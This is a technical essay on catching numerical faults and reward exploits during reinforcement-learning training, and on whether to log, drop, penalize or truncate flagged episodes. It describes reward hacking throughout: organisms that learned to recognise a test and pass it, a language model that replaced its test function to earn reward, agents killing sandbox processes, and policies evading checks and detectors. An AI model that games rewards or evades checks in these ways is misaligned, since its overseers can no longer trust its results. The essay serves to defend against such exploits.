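*High System-Code Security with Low Overhead* (Wagner, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2015) presents ASAP, a tool that removes checks to keep a program's overhead within a limit the user sets, such as 5%. ASAP runs the program on a typical workload, estimates how much time each check takes, and removes the most time-consuming ones until the rest fit the limit. This works because a few checks inside busy loops cause most of the slowdown. Removing 1% of the checks eliminated 47% of the overhead on average. On the programs that suited the method, ASAP kept 87% of the checks and usually stayed at or close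 to 5% overhead.

ASAP did not work well for many programs. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer slowed the SPEC programs by 71% on average, and ASAP reduced the slowdown to below 5% for 7 of 12 programs. With AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors, it did so for 8 of 14. In the remaining programs, much of the slowdown came from sources that removing checks does not affect, such as a slower memory allocator.

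ASAP relies on the idea that bugs are more common in "cold" code, which runs rarely and gets little testing. According to a project page from EPFL, where the tool was developed, 83% of the vulnerabilities in a public catalogue were in cold code. One of them was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory. OpenSSL's test suite never ran the code containing the flaw, so ASAP estimated that the check for it added no overhead and kept it. The protected web server handled only 5% fewer requests.

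ASAP should suit reward code. A physics engine may run its inner loops thousands of times per step, while the walker's reward formula runs once, so ASAP would tend to remove checks from the physics and keep the one on the division, which catches states A and B. However, a removed check stays off for the whole run, and the policy may move into states that the check would have caught. Random sampling leaves no check off permanently, so an engineer could sample the time-consuming checks that ASAP would remove and keep the others on at every step.

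*LiteRace* (Marino, Musuvathi and Narayanasamy, 2009) applies the same idea about cold code while the program runs. It looks for data races, which occur when two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. LiteRace checks every call when a thread starts using a function, then lowers the rate in stages to 0.1%. It samples in bursts of ten consecutive calls. By recording 1.8% of memory accesses, it found about 70% of the races, while a random 10% sample of function calls found only 24%. On realistic programs it added 28% to the running time, whereas recording everything made them take 7.5 times as long.

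Random sampling would catch a larger share of numerical faults than of data races. A race involves two memory accesses, and a tool must record both to detect it. If the tool samples them independently at 10%, it records both only 1% of the time. A division by zero happens in a single step, so sampling 10% of steps catches 10% of these faults.

LiteRace's method would do worse on the walker. The reward formula runs at every step, so LiteRace would treat it as well-tested code and soon lower the sampling rate to 0.1%. State A is a rare input to a line of code that runs often, and counting function calls can't detect it. The sampler would need to count kinds of input, for example by grouping energy values by powers of ten and checking the first hundred steps in each group. The first step with zero energy would then get a full check, however often the line had run before. After a check fires,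 the sampler should raise its rate for similar steps so that engineers can see how quickly the fault is spreading.

The largest deployment is GWP-ASan, a family of memory-error detectors. *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes versions that run on phones, in browsers and on servers with almost no measurable slowdown. The tools place a small random share of a program's memory allocations next to forbidden pages, and any access to those pages produces a report. Some versions also sample whole processes. Android, for instance, turns the tool on in one of every 128 process launches. On Google's servers alone, GWP-ASan reports led to fixes for more than 300 bugs in 2019 and more than 550 in 2023, all of which earlier testing had missed.

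Roughly half of the bugs in the Google data appeared only once, and Serebryany and colleagues suspect that many rarer ones have never appeared. They stress that the tool is not a defence against attacks, because its chance of catching any single error is so low. An attacker may need an error only once, whereas an optimizer normally needs many repetitions to learn a behaviour, which gives a sampled check more chances to catch the error. However, a single enormous reward can be enough to do damage.

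The Linux version, KFENCE, samples by time. By default it selects one allocation every 100 milliseconds, so a program that makes millions of allocations can't drive up the overhead. Time-based sampling would keep the overhead steady in training too, but it would select fast steps less often. A walker that stands still may be much faster to simulate than one that runs, because its contacts with the ground hardly change. If its steps take a tenth of the time, each is about a tenth as likely to be selected. Sampling by step count is therefore safer.

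### Checking the highest rewards

An exploit affects training by earning a high reward, so it makes sense to use some of the checks on the episodes with the highest rewards. Suppose training produces 100 episodes a second, and in one episode per thousand the walker stands still and earns 10,000, far more than in any legitimate episode. Checking a random 1% of episodes would take 1,000 seconds on average to catch one of these. Checking the 1% with the highest rewards takes the same amount of compute and would catch the first one, after about 10 seconds.

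The total reward can be a poor guide if the exploit is brief. A walker that enters state B once per episode gains 8 on a total of about 2,000. If totals without the exploit typically vary by 50, that episode won't stand out. Selecting episodes by their highest single-step efficiency, measured before the cap, would be better.

When a grader gives only 0 or 1, thousands of answers tie for the highest reward, so advantage is more useful for choosing which answers to check. It is large for a lone success in a group and zero when the whole group succeeds. The answers with the highest advantages, such as the fraudulent kernels in *Kevin*, change the policy most.

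Part of the budget should still go to random steps, because some faults lower the reward. If an overflow turns a large reward for good walking into a negative number, the policy learns to avoid good walking, and the affected episodes never appear among the highest scores.

Liblit and colleagues developed a method that could help explain why certain episodes score highly. They ran the encryption program ccrypt 2,990 times and checked 1,710 simple conditions, such as whether a function returned zero, at a sampling rate of one in 1,000. The program crashed in 88 runs. Only two conditions were true in at least one crash and never in a successful run, and one of them led directly to the bug. In training, an engineer could record conditions such as "energy is zero" and look for those much more common in the top episodes than in the rest. The result would be less clear-cut, because some episodes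 score highly without a bug.

### Replaying logged episodes

A step's reward is known only after the step has run, so the program has to go back to check the steps with the highest rewards. For the reward formula, this is simple because the program can store the inputs, here distance and energy, and run the formula again with every check on. To check the simulator, the program has to repeat the episode from a log of the actions.

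Replaying takes slightly more computing than checking during the run, because it repeats the simulation. In the earlier example, replaying 1% of the episodes in the slowed simulator would add 6% to the total computing instead of 5.4%. But another machine can replay episodes while training continues, so the other simulators don't have to wait for the slowed one. Engineers can also apply several tools to the same episode, one after another. For a language model, the log contains the finished answer, so engineers can rerun the grader without having the model generate any text.

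The logs are a manageable size. Twelve motor commands of four bytes each come to 48 bytes per step. At 100,000 steps a second, that is 4.8 megabytes a second, or about 415 gigabytes a day. A project could delete the logs after each round of checks. LiteRace similarly records events during the run and looks for races in them afterwards. On realistic programs, its logs grew by 5 megabytes a second, compared with 160 for a complete record.

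Making a replay reproduce the original run is harder. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum, mihai.anca13, described a simulated robot arm in a scene with a mug. After a seemingly random number of steps, the mug's position, velocity and other data all became NaN, in one case even though the arm had not touched it. Neither replaying the actions from a failed episode nor trying every possible starting position of the mug reproduced the problem.

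The thread doesn't establish the cause, but the same actions can lead to different results for several reasons. The simulator may use random numbers, or keep hidden values from earlier steps to speed up its calculations. On a GPU, the order of additions can vary between runs, which affects the rounding. In double precision, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Differences are usually far smaller, but in a simulation with many collisions they can grow until the two runs look nothing alike.

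A sanitizer can cause such a difference, because the compiler may arrange the arithmetic differently when it adds the checks. The checked simulator might then follow a slightly different path and never reach the fault. Saving the complete state at regular intervals limits this problem, because a replay can start just before the suspicious step, which leaves the checked and unchecked versions little time to diverge.

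Engineers can test whether a saved state is good enough. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a method for a benchmark of AI agents that had no function for saving its state. The researchers wrote one, restored five copies of each saved state, and compared digital fingerprints of the copies. All 144 tests passed. Comparing fingerprints also detected a deliberate change to one field of a saved state in all 45 cases. But they point out that a fingerprint can't reveal anything the saved state leaves out, such as a hidden value in a physics engine. The only way to find such an omission is to continue from the saved state and compare the results with the original run.

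Language-model agents that use ordinary software are harder to replay. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 recorded attempts at programming tasks (72%) replayed exactly. In the rest, the commands printed values that differ from one run to the next. The first difference typically appeared at step 26, nearly always in the printed output rather than in the files. This success rate is good enough for estimating how common a fault is, unless the fault itself makes episodes hard to replay, as an exploit that depends on timing would.

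Recording everything that can vary would solve the problem in principle. *Themis* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing file systems, notes that VMware once sold a feature that did this for a whole virtual machine and slowed it by about 5%. The feature worked only on single-processor machines, and VMware later withdrew it. A training run on many processors and GPUs is much harder to record. For most projects, it is more realistic to save states often, compare each replay with the log, and count the replays that don't match.

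### Optimizers that adapt to the check

A policy can change in response to a check that affects its reward, whereas a bug in ordinary software stays the same when someone looks for it. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Charles Ofria's research on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from becoming faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

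The copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves. They therefore passed the test, then went back to copying quickly in the normal environment.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster for the rest of its life. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the system ran and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

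The anecdote is about evolution, and the test was for copying speed, not arithmetic. But the first two tests failed for reasons that could apply to a sampled check in training. The organisms could recognize the first test, and a mutant could pass the second by luck because it was tested only once. The final fix measured the organisms' behavior in the environment where they benefited from it, much as a sanitizer does when it stays on during training.

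A policy could recognize a checked step in several ways. If the check makes the step ten times slower, a language-model agent that can read the clock may notice. An agent with access to files might find the sanitizer's library. If checked episodes always begin from the same few positions, even a simple robot policy could learn to behave differently there, though a walker that senses only its joints and balance has far fewer cues. Selecting episodes for replay after they have ended removes the problem, because the policy's behavior can't depend on a choice that hasn't been made yet.

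When a sampled check only writes to a log, a checked step earns the same reward as an unchecked one, so training gives the policy no incentive to recognize checked steps and act differently on them. That changes if the program also takes away the reward or applies a penalty when the check fires.

Exploiting the fault only occasionally, as Ofria's organisms did, would do much less to help a policy evade a check that samples steps from every episode. If the policy can't tell which steps are sampled, the number of detections is proportional to the number of faulty steps. At 100,000 steps a second, a policy that used the exploit in one step per thousand would lose 99.9% of the benefit, and a 1% sample would still catch it about once a second.

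## Dropping, penalizing or ending the affected episode

A check that only logs faults doesn't affect what the policy learns, but the program can't always leave a faulty reward in place. One NaN can ruin an update, and each false reward of 10 makes the walker more likely to stand still. The program can drop the episode, end it early, replace the reward or subtract a penalty. Each of these changes the rewards used in training, so the policy may learn to trigger the check or to exploit faults that the check misses.

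### Dropping flagged episodes

Suppose a policy earns 10 in half of its episodes and 2 in the other half, an average of 6. If it triggers a division by zero in every poor episode and the program drops flagged episodes, the average rises to 10. Triggering the fault in only half of the poor episodes raises the average to 7.3, so an optimizer can approach this strategy gradually.

The walker could easily learn to switch its motors off and lie still after a stumble. Distance and energy would then both be zero, so the check would fire and the program would drop the whole episode, including the stumble.

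Training really does follow the average of the remaining episodes. Let R be the total reward of an episode, J the average of R over episodes without an exception, and ∇log p the direction in which to change the policy to make a given episode more likely. Differentiating J gives

∇J = average of (R − J)·∇log p over the episodes without an exception

A plain policy-gradient method makes exactly this update if it drops the flagged episodes and measures the others against their own average, J. A flagged episode then contributes nothing, as if it had earned J. This removes the advantage of an exploit that would have earned more than J, but it also means the policy benefits from triggering the check in an episode that would otherwise have earned less.

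The incentive to trigger errors is narrower under GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. If every attempt at a hard problem earns 2, the group's average is 2 no matter how many the program drops, so the policy gains nothing by triggering errors just because a problem is hard. It still gains by triggering an error in an attempt that is going worse than the others in its group. Rerunning a flagged attempt until one finishes without an exception creates the same incentive, because the final result comes only from clean attempts.

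Dropping an episode is safe when the policy can't influence which episodes are dropped, as with a random hardware failure. Zarov and colleagues accepted dropping for sessions lost to infrastructure problems during the Avalon-M1 run but rejected a design in which the agents could have caused the loss. Some of their graders ran the agents' programs inside a jail, which restricts what a program can reach. If a jail failure had stopped grading with an error, an agent could have disabled the jail and turned every grade into an error. These graders therefore record a jail failure in the result's metadata instead of aborting the session.

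In 25 environments, agents in that run ended their own sessions by probing the platform, for instance by killing processes that the sandbox needed or moving system libraries. Zarov and colleagues don't suggest that the agents were trying to escape a bad grade, but if a program drops such sessions, training can favour the behaviour without any such intent.

An engineer can test for this by comparing the rewards that flagged and unflagged episodes earned up to the same step. If the flagged episodes had earned less before the check fired, and their share is rising, the policy may be using the fault to erase its failures. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a falling robot may also be more likely to cause numerical faults by accident.

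### Ending the episode at the fault

Many robot simulators end the episode when the physics produces an invalid number. mjlab's optional `nan_detection` setting ends the episode in any environment that contains a NaN and resets that environment while the others continue. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movements, also ends episodes on NaNs. In Gymnasium's *Ant*, a task with a four-legged robot, the episode ends as soon as any value in the robot's state is no longer finite.

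Ending an episode replaces all later rewards with zero. If the policy would have earned 2 per step for another 100 steps, the fault lowers its return by 200, but if it would have lost 1 per step, the fault raises its return by 100. Tasks that reward speed often subtract a fixed amount per step, so a policy that would take many more steps to finish gets a higher return by crashing the simulator.

In the standard robot tasks, ending an episode early usually lowers the total reward, so the agent has an incentive to avoid NaNs. Ant gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot is "healthy", plus a reward for moving forward. Gymnasium's one-legged Hopper task gives the same bonus and lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for an episode of 1,000 steps. A hopper that collected rewards at that rate and triggered a NaN halfway through would lose 1,900. DeepMind's dm_control keeps the rewards of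 nearly all its tasks between 0 and 1, so ending those episodes early could never raise the total.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how strong this effect can be in a form of imitation learning that uses a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the policy's actions from an expert's, and the policy gets more reward the more its actions are classified as the expert's. In one test, an untrained discriminator gave every action the same score, so every step gave the same positive reward whatever the robot did. The policy still reached a score of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's, because it collected more reward the longer the robot stayed upright.

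Another common reward formula in imitation learning can be negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained policy from the expert, so most steps receive negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues report that policies commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Those policies ended their episodes in ordinary ways, such as falling, but a numerical exception that ends the episode would avoid the remaining negative rewards just as well.

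A second experiment, in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), tested the effect of the reward's sign by adding constants to the rewards of simple control tasks to make them always positive or always negative. With negative rewards, the usual practice of assigning zero value to everything after an episode ends did not produce the best policy for Pendulum, a standard balancing task, with any of the algorithms compared. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse the incentive to keep an episode going when a fault can end it early.

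Ending the episode can still reward the fault if the walker keeps its false 10 for the last step. Normal walking earns 2 per step, so triggering the fault earns more when fewer than five steps remain, including the current one. A policy that can sense the time might learn this. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues gave a simulated hopper the remaining time as an input, and it learned to leap forward and fall just before the limit, which added to its distance.

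Before version 5, Gymnasium's Ant and Hopper environments mistakenly gave the healthy bonus even on steps when the robot was unhealthy. With the default settings, the episode ended at the first such step, so the mistake added at most 1 to an episode's total reward. An invalid value for the robot's forward position could cause a more serious problem. The forward reward for that step would also be invalid, and ending the episode would not keep it out of the update. The program would have to replace that reward too.

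Hopper requires the robot's angles and velocities to lie between −100 and 100. It has no separate test for NaNs, but a NaN fails this one because it is not inside any interval. Gymnasium applies the test before it clips velocities to between −10 and 10 for the policy's observations. If it clipped first, an infinite velocity would become 10 and pass the test, just as the cap hides the walker's infinite efficiency.

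Ending episodes can also prevent the policy from learning the task. mjlab's documentation calls its `nan_detection` setting "a band-aid, not a cure" and gives the example of a robot that never learns to grasp an object because grasping produces NaNs, which end the episode before the robot gets the reward. This can happen even if only some grasps cause NaNs. Suppose a completed grasp earns a reward of 100, hovering near the object earns 15, and nine grasps in ten cause a NaN. Grasping then earns 10 on average, so the policy learns to hover. The documentation recommends finding the cause with mjlab's NaN guard first, using `nan_detection` only to keep training stable in the meantime, and monitoring how many episodes it ends.

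### Cutting the episode off without a verdict

Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes two ways for an episode to stop. Termination means that the end is part of the task, as when a robot falls over. Truncation means that something outside the task stopped the episode, usually a time limit. The difference affects the value function, a network in many training methods that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. If r is the reward for the last step, s′ the state after it, V the prediction and γ a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less, the network learns from the target

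r after termination

r + γ·V(s′) after truncation

With γ = 0.99, a policy that receives a reward of 2 per step indefinitely has a value of 2/(1 − 0.99), or 200, and one that receives −1 per step has a value of −100. Termination sets the future value to zero in both cases. Truncation uses the network's predicted value instead, so if the network is accurate, the estimate is close to the return the policy would have received by continuing.

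A numerical fault is a defect in the program, not part of the task, so truncation seems the better fit. However, mjlab's example configuration sets `time_out=False`, which treats a NaN as a termination. Termination at least discourages the fault when rewards are positive, whereas truncation is meant to be neutral.

Pardo and colleagues argue that filling in the prediction is valid for any early ending that is not part of the task, though their experiments concerned time limits. They trained simulated hoppers and walkers in episodes of 300 steps, then let them continue for up to a million. Policies trained with truncation did significantly better than those trained with termination. With training episodes of only 200 steps, a hopper learned to keep going for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, especially on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged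 running robot.

Truncation can reward a policy for causing an exception, which it may be able to do even though it can't make a time limit arrive sooner. Suppose a walker lunges forward and is about to fall. The value function has mostly seen fast walkers that stay upright, so it predicts another 200 points, although this walker would earn only 10. If an exception occurs before the fall, the policy gets credit for 200. The program never simulates the fall, so training doesn't correct the prediction. The method needs reliable predictions, as Pardo and colleagues acknowledge, and a policy that can control when an episode stops will tend to stop it where the predictions are unreliable.

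If s′ contains a NaN, the prediction will too. The program can instead discard the faulty step, treat the previous step as the last, and take the prediction from the last valid state. This also removes a false reward like the walker's 10. The action that caused the fault then gets no feedback, just as it would if the program dropped the whole episode. But the program keeps the valid steps before the fault, which matters in a long episode.

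### Replacing the reward

The simplest repair is to replace a faulty reward with zero, but the effect depends on the task's usual rewards. Zero is a mild punishment for a walker that normally receives 2 per step, but the best reward available in a task that gives -1 per step. Any later check for non-finite rewards will also miss the fault, so the program needs to count the replacements to keep a record of it.

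In the forum post *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, MrDracoG, a user of the training library Ray, reported that large actions could turn a simulated robot's joint states into NaNs. All the environments ended up returning a reward of 0.0. The user let training continue for 30 million steps, hoping the policy would learn to avoid large actions, but it didn't.

Most of the policy's weights had become NaN, so it could no longer learn anything, and the post is not evidence that a reward of zero fails to discourage faults. The zero rewards had hidden the failure by making the policy appear to learn slowly. When the user changed the program to stop at the first NaN, the policy's actions were already invalid before the simulator received them, and the user traced the problem to the gradients.

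False zeros were also a concern in the Avalon-M1 run. Zarov and colleagues point out that a session lost to an error can be repeated or left out, whereas the optimizer treats a mistaken grade of zero as a real result. They add that these zeros correlate with behaviour, so they bias what the policy learns as well as adding noise.

Suppose long answers are right 80% of the time and short ones 60%, but the grader times out on 30% of the long answers and returns a reward of zero. Long answers then average a reward of 0.56, so the policy learns to write short ones. If timeouts are unrelated to correctness and the program drops the affected answers, long answers still average 0.8. A sanitizer can cause the same bias if it wrongly flags fast gaits and the program replaces those rewards with zero, because the robot then learns to walk slowly.

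Whether to drop an episode depends on whether the agent could benefit from the fault. An agent has no reason to seek a false zero, so dropping an episode that has one removes a bias. But if the agent can cause an error at will to escape a bad grade, dropping the episode introduces a bias. An engineer therefore has to ask whether the policy could plausibly learn to trigger the check, and what reward it would get if it didn't.

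A different replacement removes the incentive to trigger the fault, whatever the sign of the rewards. Let m be the lowest reward that a legitimate step can give. The lowest possible discounted total from any point onwards is m/(1 − γ), which is −100 if m is −1 and γ is 0.99. If the program ends the episode at the fault and gives this amount in place of the last reward, triggering the fault can never earn more than continuing. The drawback is that a false alarm in this example lowers the total by 300 if the policy would otherwise have earned 200, and the optimizer may then steer the policy away from good behaviour.

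Kostrikov and colleagues solved a related problem by treating the end of an episode as a state that the policy stays in forever, with its own reward per step. Their discriminator learns that reward by comparing how the expert's and the policy's episodes end. An engineer who wants to discourage numerical faults could instead set the reward by hand for episodes that end in one. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the state's total reward in advance with a formula like m/(1 − γ), where m is the reward per step and γ is the discount factor. Training was much less stable, which is a reason to be wary of large one-off rewards or penalties.

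### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the policy keeps a reward g from the exploit, pays a penalty c, and the episode ends. Continuing honestly would have earned V. The exploit is worth g − c, so the penalty deters it only if

c > g − V

Suppose a walker has 100 steps left and would earn a return V of 200 by finishing them without triggering the fault. If the fault earns a reward g of 10, ending the episode is enough to discourage it without a penalty. In a task where the reward is −1 per step, V is −100 for the same number of steps, so ending the episode early lets the agent avoid that loss. The penalty then has to exceed 100, even if the fault itself earns nothing.

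If the episode continues after the fault, the later rewards are roughly the same whether or not the fault occurred. The penalty then only has to exceed the difference between the faulty reward and the correct one, which is 8 for the walker.

Checking only a sample of steps raises the required penalty sharply. Let q be the share of exploits that the check catches. Suppose a caught exploit loses its reward g and costs c, an uncaught one keeps g, and the alternative earns nothing. Ignoring later rewards, the exploit's average payoff is (1 − q)g − q·c, which is negative only if

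c > g(1 − q)/q

At q = 1%, the penalty has to exceed 99g, or 990 for the walker's reward of 10. Because honest walking earns 2 per step, 790 is enough in practice. With either penalty, a single false alarm would cancel the reward from hundreds of steps of honest walking. If the program clips rewards after subtracting the penalty, most of the penalty disappears.

Under GRPO, even a very large penalty may not deter an exploit. Suppose seven of eight attempts are honest and earn the same reward, while the eighth uses an exploit that earns more. If the check misses the exploit, that attempt's advantage is +2.65. If the check catches it and the penalty lowers its reward below the others, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 20 or 20,000, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a 1% sample, GRPO reinforces the exploit 99 times for every time it discourages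 it. The exploit's average advantage is negative only if the check catches it more than half the time.

Sampled checks are therefore useful for finding faults but a poor basis for penalties. A project that uses penalties should run the check on every step or every answer, which is practical for simple checks on reward code and for most language-model graders.

### An experiment with dropping and penalties

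No experiment appears to compare these responses for numerical exceptions. The closest evidence is from December 2025, when researchers tested dropping and penalizing episodes against a different exploit in language-model training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for the right format.

The program ran the tests by calling `run_tests`, and a loophole let the model's answer replace that function with its own version. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 updates with GRPO. When training ended after 200 updates, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

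The researchers then added detectors. When a detector flagged an answer, the program either subtracted a penalty or dropped the answer from the update. The researchers trained each combination three times.

With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced the exploit to about 0% of answers, and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. In both cases the model also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

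Some exploit attempts remained because dropping removed only the answers that exploited the loophole successfully. The model could still earn full reward for a correct answer that also replaced the test function, and such attempts became more common during training. This fits the derivation for dropped episodes, where the update doesn't push the model away from the exploit, so training on similar answers can make it more common. A walker might behave the same way. If the program drops every zero-energy step, the policy can still earn more by using very little energy, which moves it towards the fault.

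With imperfect detectors, dropping failed more often than the penalty. One detector, a linear probe of the model's internal activity, classified only about 80% of answers correctly. With this probe, the exploit took hold in one run with dropping and in none with the penalty. Another detector, a second language model acting as a judge, was right only about half the time, and the exploit took hold in two of three runs with dropping. Across all accuracy levels, the exploit appeared in more than 20% of answers in four runs with dropping and one with the penalty.

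In one failed run, the detector flagged more than half of all answers. Dropping them left so few answers in each update that the few exploits it had missed carried much more weight. At the same detector accuracy, the percentage of problems solved was about 2.3 points lower for models trained with penalties, probably because legitimate answers were also penalized.

The penalty failed in only one run, in which the researchers had deliberately made the detector wrong 10% of the time. A caught exploit lost 3 points and ended with 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. An uncaught exploit kept 3.5, so exploits averaged 0.8, still more than an honest wrong answer. When a penalty is subtracted from the exploit's full reward, it must exceed the exploit's gain over an honest wrong answer divided by the share of exploits caught. Here that threshold was 3/0.9, or 3.33, so the penalty of 3 was slightly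 too small. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have made the average exploit reward negative, but it would also have punished honest answers more heavily.

The experiment used one small model, one loophole and few runs per setting. Its detectors also differ from a sanitizer. In the runs where the exploit took over, their accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, perhaps because the model learned to write answers that misled them. In one run the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. A policy can't stop a division-by-zero check from firing by writing misleading answers, but it can learn to avoid dividing by zero while still exploiting the formula.

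### Faults the check can't see

An exception check catches the walker's state B but misses state C, in which one motor twitches as the walker topples. If the program subtracts a penalty in state B, the policy gets more reward by twitching the motor. The check then stops firing, even though the walker still topples.

The reweighting formula from the section on testing shows when this matters. Without a penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of both B and C, relative to honest walking, by exp(Δ/β). Here Δ is the extra reward and β is the strength of the pull towards the starting policy. Suppose B starts with a probability of one in a million and C one in a billion. The table compares only logging B with penalizing it enough to eliminate it.

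| Δ/β | B, logging only | C, logging only | B, with penalty | C, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77% | 0.08% | almost 0% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 98.6% |

In the first row the penalty works, because training isn't strong enough to make C common. In the second row the policy exploits the formula nearly all the time with or without the penalty. The check fires in 99.9% of cases with logging only, so an engineer can hardly miss the problem, but it almost never fires with the penalty, so the fault appears to have gone away.

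Dropping flagged episodes has a similar effect. An episode in state B then counts as average while one in state C keeps its full reward, so the policy still gains by moving to C. Repairing only the division by zero would carry the same risk, because it would also leave C in place.

Such a shift happened in the Avalon-M1 run. In a set of coding tasks called OpenSWE, agents could find the solution in the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues blocked this route, agents fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team blocked the first route rather than penalizing its use, but under either approach agents gain by finding another route to the same reward.

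Logging without a penalty keeps the check informative, but the policy continues to learn the exploit until someone acts. That is acceptable if an engineer sees the alert within minutes and can stop the run, but much less attractive if the run continues unattended over a weekend. Zarov and colleagues favoured restraint for a different reason. Their own protective measures sometimes blocked honest work, so they recommend that flags raised while a program runs should only inform, and that the system should be able to reconsider any decision to block.

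For most projects, a reasonable default is to discard the faulty step and truncate the episode, so that non-finite values stay out of the update, and to log everything else without changing the reward. The program should count the discarded steps and record the policy's reward before each one, since a policy may learn to cause them. If an exploit would do serious damage before anyone could respond, a penalty may be worth the risk. A project that uses a penalty should also keep a different check that only logs, such as a range check on the walker's efficiency before the cap. If the penalized exceptions disappear while that check fires more often, the policy has probably moved from B to C.

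## When to halt training and how to repair the fault

Discarding faulty steps can keep a run going for weeks, but it can also delay a repair while the policy learns to exploit the same faulty formula in states that no check flags. One exception in a day of training is no reason to stop. If exceptions become more frequent as the reward rises, the policy is probably learning to exploit the fault, and the training done since the increase began may have to be discarded.

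### Isolated, steady and rising faults

The table gives invented counts from three training runs of the walker. Each update uses 409,600 steps, and a range check flags every step whose efficiency is outside the limits. The program only logs these steps, so each still earns 10 instead of the usual 2.

| Update | Flagged steps, isolated fault | Flagged steps, steady rate | Flagged steps, rising rate | Average reward per step, rising rate |
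|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 110 | 0 | 37 | 16 | 2.00 |
| 120 | 0 | 44 | 130 | 2.00 |
| 130 | 0 | 41 | 1,000 | 2.02 |
| 140 | 0 | 39 | 8,200 | 2.16 |

An isolated fault needs a saved state and an engineer to look at it within a few days. When a run steadily produces 40 faults per update, the standard deviation is about 6 if the faults are independent, so 60 would be a warning, but 44 is within normal variation. A walker that stands still produces a long cluster of flagged steps, so counting affected episodes is safer than counting steps.

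Rates can stay steady during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained code models for 400 steps on a test suite that accepted some wrong programs. The reward given to wrong programs stayed flat, and the models improved anyway.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports that when a grader wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The review also describes a fault that gave a reward only half the time. The model did not exploit it, probably because honest answers received more reward on average. An intermittent fault would still be a problem for the walker, because receiving 10 half the time averages 5.

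With the rising rate, the count grows eightfold every ten updates, but the average reward barely moves until update 130. By update 140, the faulty steps supply 9% of all reward. Waiting for the reward curve to jump would therefore waste 20 or 30 updates. A better signal is flagged episodes earning more than the others while their share grows.

### A staged rule for the walker

The thresholds below are also invented. A real project would set them from its own background rate. The program counts flagged steps whether or not it discards them.

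| Stage | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Log | a finite efficiency outside the limits | record the state, action, distance and energy |
| Quarantine | a NaN or infinite efficiency, or more than 60 flagged steps in an update | discard the flagged steps and truncate their episodes |
| Pause updates | the count doubles within ten updates after quarantine starts | freeze the policy, protect old checkpoints and alert an engineer |
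| Halt | an engineer confirms a spreading false reward, or a NaN reaches the policy's weights | stop the run, repair the fault and roll back |

Suppose the rising count comes from state C, where the walker topples while one motor twitches. The count passes 60 at about update 117, and quarantine begins. If the count then levels off, quarantine has removed the policy's incentive to reach that state. If it keeps doubling, the policy is probably earning reward in similar states just inside the limits, so the program pauses updates. The simulator can keep running with the policy frozen, which gives the engineer more examples of the fault.

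*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a form of quarantine throughout the training of two language models. A grader set the reward of confirmed exploits to zero before the program calculated each group's average and advantages. Engineers also audited stored attempts for new exploits. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts for both models, although this figure excludes any exploits the grader missed.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as exploiting its reward once exploits outnumber correct answers, or once its rate of correct answers falls below half the starting model's. These criteria are reasonable for classifying finished experiments, but halting a run only when it meets one of them is far too late.

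### Idle hardware and false rewards

Pausing leaves expensive hardware idle while someone investigates. Suppose the investigation takes T hours, the alarm is real with probability p, and a clean checkpoint is preserved. Pausing loses T hours of training whether or not the alarm is real. Continuing loses those hours only if the alarm is real and the work has to be rolled back, so the expected loss is pT. On this comparison alone, continuing is never worse.

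Two things can make pausing better. Other jobs may be able to use the hardware, and continuing may do damage that restoring the weights doesn't undo. Let v be the share of the hardware's value that other jobs recover, and D the hours needed to repair the extra damage. Pausing is better if

(1 − v)·T < p·(T + D)

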